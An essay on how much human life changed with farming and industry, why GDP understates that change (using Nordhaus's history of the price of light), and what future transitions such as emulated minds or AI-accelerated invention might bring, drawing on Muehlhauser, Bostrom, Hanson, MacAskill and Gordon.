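Most foragers moved often and stored little food. Farmers stayed near their fields and stored their harvests, so villages could grow into cities and rulers had something to tax. People who lived close to one another and to their animals also caught more infections, which may help explain why farmers were shorter than the foragers before them.

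On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky guesses that quality of life fell noticeably as farming spread, and that more people probably lived under strict hierarchy or in slavery. He stresses how little we know, and might conclude that health had improved if he trusted the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy more.

All this happened with almost no economic growth by modern standards, and most people stayed close to subsistence. Farming changed where people lived, what they ate and who ruled them, over so many generations that hardly anyone could have noticed.

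### What industry changed

Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to measure the effects of the Industrial Revolution in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He listed the main aspects of human well-being, looked for measures with estimates going back to 1000 BCE, and compared how much each changed before and after industrialization. He chose life expectancy, income per person, extreme poverty, energy use, military power and democracy.

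The measures of energy use and military power come from the historian Ian Morris, who covered only the most developed parts of the West and the East. Energy use includes food, fuel and raw materials. Military power combines the number of fighters, the force of their weapons, their speed and their supplies. Muehlhauser uses military power as a stand-in for technology in general, because a society that can fly bombs around the world can also fly passengers.

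All six measures turn sharply upwards (or, for poverty, downwards) soon after 1800. World life expectancy may have varied by about 5 years before then, but by 2000 it had risen by about 36 years. Morris scores the West's military power at 250 in 2000, while no society before 1600 reaches 0.2. Figures from Tupy (2019) show the same sharp change in other parts of life.

| Measure | Early figure | Recent figure |
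|---|---|---|
| Children who die before the age of five | 43% (1800) | under 4% |
| People who cannot read | 88% (1800) | 13% |
| People in extreme poverty | 90% (1820) | under 10% |
| People living in a democracy | 0.87% (1816) | 56% (2015) |
| World life expectancy | 30 years (1870) | 72 years |

In a companion post, *Three wild speculations from amateur quantitative macrohistory*, Muehlhauser sums up recorded history as "Everything was awful for a very long time, and then the industrial revolution happened." The break is real, but his charts make it look tidier than the evidence supports. He had almost no early data for life expectancy, poverty and democracy and drew nearly flat lines, which can't show whether these measures moved together before 1800.

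His income figures come from De Long's preferred series, in which average income rises about 33-fold between 1800 and 2000. Without the fourfold adjustment for new goods, the rise is about eightfold, still far more than the roughly twofold range of the previous centuries.

Muehlhauser found no long-run data on happiness or on social ties such as trust and friendship. He isn't sure that happiness improved as dramatically as the other measures, although he thinks happiness may matter most. He also suspects that slavery, which he considers a better test of freedom than democracy, didn't follow the other trends until about 1900.

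Many of the gains in the table can't happen twice. Child mortality can fall by at most another four percentage points. Muehlhauser reports that curing every cancer would add only 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the worldwide gain since industrialisation. Another transition could change life as much only by changing things that have varied little so far, such as the maximum human lifespan or the kinds of minds that exist.

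### What the price of light shows about GDP

Economic output is a poor guide to how much life changes, because statisticians have trouble comparing periods in which people buy different things. They adjust spending for inflation by tracking the prices of particular goods. When a new product replaces an old one, they can easily miss how much better it is.

Nordhaus examined the example of light in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* People have always wanted light, and its quantity is easy to measure. He burned 9 kg of wood and recorded the firelight with a light meter, then measured the light from a Roman lamp filled with sesame oil, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. The table gives some of his results, as reported in HumanProgress's *Lighting costs near nothing now*. Lumens measure the amount of visible light.

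| Source of light | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Candle of whale wax | 0.10 |
| Early gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |

Nordhaus estimates that a Palaeolithic family had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, to get 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which a 60-watt filament bulb gives in about 70 minutes. By 1800, the same amount of light took about five hours of work. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* finds that the average efficiency of British lighting rose about a thousandfold between 1700 and 2000.

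A conventional price index misses most of this. According to *The Trouble with GDP* (2017), Nordhaus found that the price of light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992 when measured by the prices of the things people bought to make it, but fell more than a hundredfold when measured per lumen-hour.

Suppose people spend $100 on light in both years. If statisticians think the price has risen fourfold, they will record a quarter as much light as before. If the price has really fallen 300-fold, people are getting 300 times as much light, and the statistics understate the change by a factor of 1,200. Nordhaus estimates that the actual factor is between 900 and 1,600.

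This enormous error has a small effect on total output, because light is a small part of it. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72% of its output on light for 300 years. When a good's share of spending stays constant, the gain in income from a lower price is roughly

share of spending × natural logarithm of the fall in price.

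Correcting a 1,200-fold error would therefore add only about 5% to the growth of total output since 1800. Over the last 6,000 years, light became 162,000 times cheaper. Equitable Growth applies the same reasoning to this period and concludes that cheaper light made people 90% richer, but its own figures give about 9%.

The example of light undermines GDP as a measure only if many other goods resemble light. Medicine, transport and communication probably do. Mokyr cites a half-serious calculation by De Long that an iPhone built with 1957 technology would have cost $150 trillion and used 30 times the world's present electricity supply. GDP counts the phone at the price people pay today. Mokyr thinks statisticians designed GDP for a "wheat-and-steel economy" and that its errors grow as innovation speeds up.

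GDP also leaves out most of the value of free goods. When a free online encyclopaedia replaces a printed one, sales of the printed volumes disappear from GDP, while the online articles add almost nothing to it. Growth rates are less informative the more the things people buy change, so they are least informative across a change of growth regime.

### Bostrom's four futures

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom avoids this problem by classifying futures by the human condition instead of output. He calls a society "posthuman" if at least one of these is true: its population exceeds a trillion, life expectancy exceeds 500 years, a large fraction of people are far more intelligent than anyone alive today, psychological suffering is rare, most people can control nearly everything they see and hear, or there is some other change of similar depth.

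Bostrom admits that these thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they show how weakly becoming posthuman is linked to economic growth. A world nineteen times richer than ours might meet none of them. But he also calculates that people who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average, so one success in medicine could make a society posthuman even if its economy hardly grew.

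He considers a permanent plateau near today's level implausible because everyone, everywhere, would have to give up technology and never return to it. Still, he allows that a very stable political system with strong surveillance might achieve this. His explanations leave out the simpler possibility that the population shrinks until too few people remain to make new discoveries.

Recurrent collapse would require something strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle had a 5% chance of ending in extinction or escape, the pattern would have an 8% chance of lasting for 50 cycles. Bostrom adds that all past collapses were local and that other societies carried on.

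Muehlhauser likewise finds no disaster in recorded history that reversed the long-run trends. By his estimates, the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people, and the First World War and the 1918 flu together killed 4.1%. He would begin to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a disaster killed about 15% of people. That is roughly four times the combined toll of the war and the flu, a multiple he calls somewhat arbitrary.

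Bostrom thinks that over a long enough period, extinction and posthumanity become more likely than either of the other patterns. If people have some chance of leaving the human condition each century, and that chance doesn't shrink quickly towards zero, they will eventually leave it. This argument doesn't depend on growth accelerating, but it also gives no reason to expect the change this century.

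### Societies of digital minds

Whole-brain emulation could meet several of Bostrom's conditions quickly. He expects that copying an emulated mind might take minutes or hours, and that each copy would start with all the original's skills.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson works out how a society of emulations might live if ordinary economics still applied. Firms would make many copies of the few hundred most productive people. As long as an extra copy earned more than its computer cost to run, someone would make one, so wages would fall until they barely covered that cost. Output would be enormous, but most workers would live near subsistence, as they did in the Malthusian economies of the past. Ordinary humans could no longer earn a living by working, but those who owned investments could become rich.

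The typical emulation in Hanson's scenario thinks about a thousand times as fast as a person. In an economy that doubled every month, it would experience about 83 years between doublings. Growth that looked explosive to humans would seem slower to the emulations than today's growth seems to us.

Karnofsky, who uses the term "digital people", focuses more on how such a society could be organised. Researchers could give copies of one person different upbringings or jobs and compare the results, which would make social science much more reliable. Digital people could live without illness or ageing. But whoever controlled their computers could control their surroundings, and might make a set of laws or rulers almost impossible to replace.

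Both accounts depend on a technology nobody has built. AI systems that aren't copies of people might not have the needs and habits that Hanson carries over from human workers. Bostrom points out that emulations could transform the economy whether or not they were conscious. But if they had no experiences, a trillion of them would be more like industrial equipment than a population.

### A century of change in ten years

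William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, even without emulations. They ask readers to imagine the inventions of the last hundred years arriving within ten years, while people and institutions make decisions at their usual speed.

Governments took 23 years after the bombing of Hiroshima to agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If events had moved ten times as fast, governments would have had a little over two years to reach agreement.

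A century of 3% growth squeezed into ten years would mean growth of about 34% a year. But MacAskill and Moorhouse focus mainly on inventions, and output could lag behind them if building factories and running medical trials still took years. Slow adoption would also protect people from some of the disruption, but it would help much less against new weapons or surveillance software, because a single government or group could use these without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

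Institutions could use AI to work faster too, as MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend. An AI system might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but it would be harder to speed up how rival governments come to trust one another or how voters find out whether a law has worked.

### Has the great break already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2010 that the singularity was over by the end of 1918. Technology had grown unpredictably, distance had lost much of its importance, and people had come to depend on machines. Markets and bureaucracies were already the vast, inhuman systems of calculation that futurists imagine.

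De Long (2013) agrees in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*. Before 1800, he writes, the economy changed so little in a century that historians could treat it as background. In today's richest cities, few people farm or make things by hand, and nobody has to be hungry, wet or cold because of a shortage of goods. He expects the next two centuries to consist largely of the rest of the world catching up. When he wrote, only 5% of people lived in countries with an average income above $40,000.

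An earlier break doesn't rule out another, since the shift to industry came after the shift to farming. De Long's point about necessities is harder to answer. A society can escape hunger only once, and further wealth may matter less to people who already have enough to eat.

The economist Robert Gordon places the greatest change slightly later. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that daily life changed more between 1870 and 1970 than at any time since. Most American homes in 1870 had no electricity or running water. By 1970 nearly all had both, and most families had a refrigerator, telephone, television and car. Gordon thinks progress since then has mostly affected entertainment, communication and computing. *The Future of Humanity* cites a similar judgement by the historian Vaclav Smil that the 1880s were the most inventive decade in history.

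Mokyr replies that productivity statistics, on which Gordon partly relies, are a poor measure of the true rate of innovation. This is a good objection to the statistics, but it doesn't undermine Gordon's comparison of homes. Someone from 1970 could cook dinner in a modern kitchen without much help, unlike someone from 1870. But the choice of room matters, because the visitor from 1970 would be much more confused by an office, or by how a teenager spends an evening.

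American income per person grew by about 2% a year through most of this history. If Gordon is right, life changed much more in some periods than in others, even though the growth rate was the same.

### Growth without change, and change without growth

Growth can be fast when people are adopting a way of life that others already have. China's long boom changed its people's lives enormously, but the city life, cars and appliances they adopted were already familiar elsewhere. Davidson's example of everyone consuming $1 million a year is similar, since some people already live that way.

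Very unequal ownership could also leave many lives much as they are. If machines did nearly all the work and a small group owned them, output could multiply while everyone else depended on whatever the owners or the government chose to share.

Radical change with little growth has a better precedent in the adoption of farming. A treatment that stopped ageing or drugs that made misery rare could also change life radically without much growth. Muehlhauser's darker example is a worldwide authoritarian government, which could reverse many of the gains since 1800 without killing a large part of the population.

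Under explosive growth, daily life could stay familiar for only a short time, because towns and cities would soon run out of land. It could stay familiar for longer if the growth came mostly from goods that need little space.
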